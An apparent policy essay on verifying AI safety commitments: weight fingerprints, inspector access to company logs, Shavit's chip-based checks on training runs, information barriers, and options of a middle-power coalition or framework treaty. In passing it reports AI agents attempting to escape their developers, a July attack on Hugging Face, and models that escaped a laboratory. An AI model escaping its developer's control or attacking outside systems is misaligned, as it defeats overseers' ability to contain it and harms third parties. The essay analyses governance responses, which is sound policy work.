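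Testers need to know that the company later runs the same model they examined. The company could give them a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters the weights. Someone would then have to compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. Even an exact match would not show whether the company had changed the model's instructions or given it new tools.

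Outsiders find it harder to see what happens inside the company. They usually cannot tell which models its staff are using, how much freedom its agents have or how many have tried to escape. Inspectors could read the logs if the company let them in. Without that access, they cannot tell whether a company that reports no incidents is safe, has not looked carefully or is lying. Victims provide one check. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the July attack whether or not OpenAI reported it, but a failed escape has no victim to report it.

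Limits on training runs are the hardest to verify. Satellites can show a large data centre, and its electricity use indicates roughly how much computing it is doing. Neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If China and the United States promised to pause training above a certain size, each would have trouble proving that the other had stopped.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to narrow this gap. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would later examine a sample of the chips, ask the developer to account for the fingerprints, and repeat small parts of the run to check the results. The method would require suitable chips, a reliable count of who owns them, and a secure place to repeat the calculations.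 No government operates such a system.

Inspection also puts trade secrets at risk, as Anthropic's redactions in the METR report showed. From 2007 British and Norwegian scientists worked on a similar problem, how inspectors could confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design. They built an "information barrier", a device that took detailed measurements but displayed only a pass or a fail. A version for AI might let a foreign inspector confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without seeing the data or code.

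tomsmilton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, argues that Britain should now specialise in such methods and can draw on London's AI security firms and research groups. It is a sensible use of British expertise, though a reliable system is unlikely to be ready within one G20 presidency. A first standard should therefore rest on things inspectors can already check, such as whether a company tested a model, kept its logs and reported an incident on time.

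### A smaller coalition or a treaty

If the G20 fails, Britain could go ahead with governments that already agree with it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see a need to work together on AI, and that Britain should help them. Middle powers are countries with real influence, but less than the United States or China. Canada, Australia, Norway, Singapore and the European Union are the obvious candidates, since their leaders signed the 21 September declaration.

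Such a coalition could enforce rules by barring companies from selling models to its hospitals, banks or ministries until they accepted independent tests and agreed to report incidents. The European Union alone has about 450 million people, so most American developers would hesitate to leave that market. The coalition could also agree on one definition of an incident within months if its members did not need Russia's agreement.

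The group could not enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, or stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Companies might release their best models elsewhere first. The United States might retaliate with tariffs or restrict access to its chips and models, which several likely members depend on. Members could bear these consequences more easily if the first rules were narrow.

The paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues for a treaty on the grounds that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from misuse of AI or loss of control over it unless they cooperate. A framework convention starts with general duties and a way of making decisions, and members add detailed protocols later. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The protocol restricted trade with countries outside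 it, which gave them a reason to join.

A treaty's weak point is its likely membership. The American president would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and Trump's administration opposes even a new forum. China might join a treaty with general duties, but it has not said whether it would accept inspections. Russia spent November blocking talks on autonomous weapons. Without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, a treaty would bind few of the companies that create the risk, even if many of the countries exposed to it joined.

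Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that a crisis could change this. It recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty texts in advance, with agreed red lines, so that governments can adopt them quickly afterwards. This would take little effort and is worth doing, because frightened governments write poor rules in a hurry. Officials could draft a good definition of an AI incident now, for example. But a prepared text gives no protection until the crisis comes, and a crisis between rival powers could make them less willing to open their laboratories.

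Britain cannot count on the American and Chinese support that Chatham House called necessary in December. China already has another venue, WAICO, if the British plan disappoints it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Xi, speaking in Shanghai in July, promised cooperation through WAICO across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. The United States looks even less likely to support anything resembling a global regulator. Its support is more plausible for a short list of facts that companies report after an incident, because it has already agreed to an incident channel with Beijing and asked American companies to hire auditors.

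Britain could combine these routes by offering the whole G20 a common definition and reporting form in 2027, while Britain, Canada and the European Union make the reports compulsory in their own laws. OpenAI and DeepSeek would then have to report on the models they sell there, and the United States and China could adopt the same form later without joining a new institution. The coalition would have little power over models that a company keeps inside its own laboratory, like those that escaped in July, until the company's own government agreed to inspect them.
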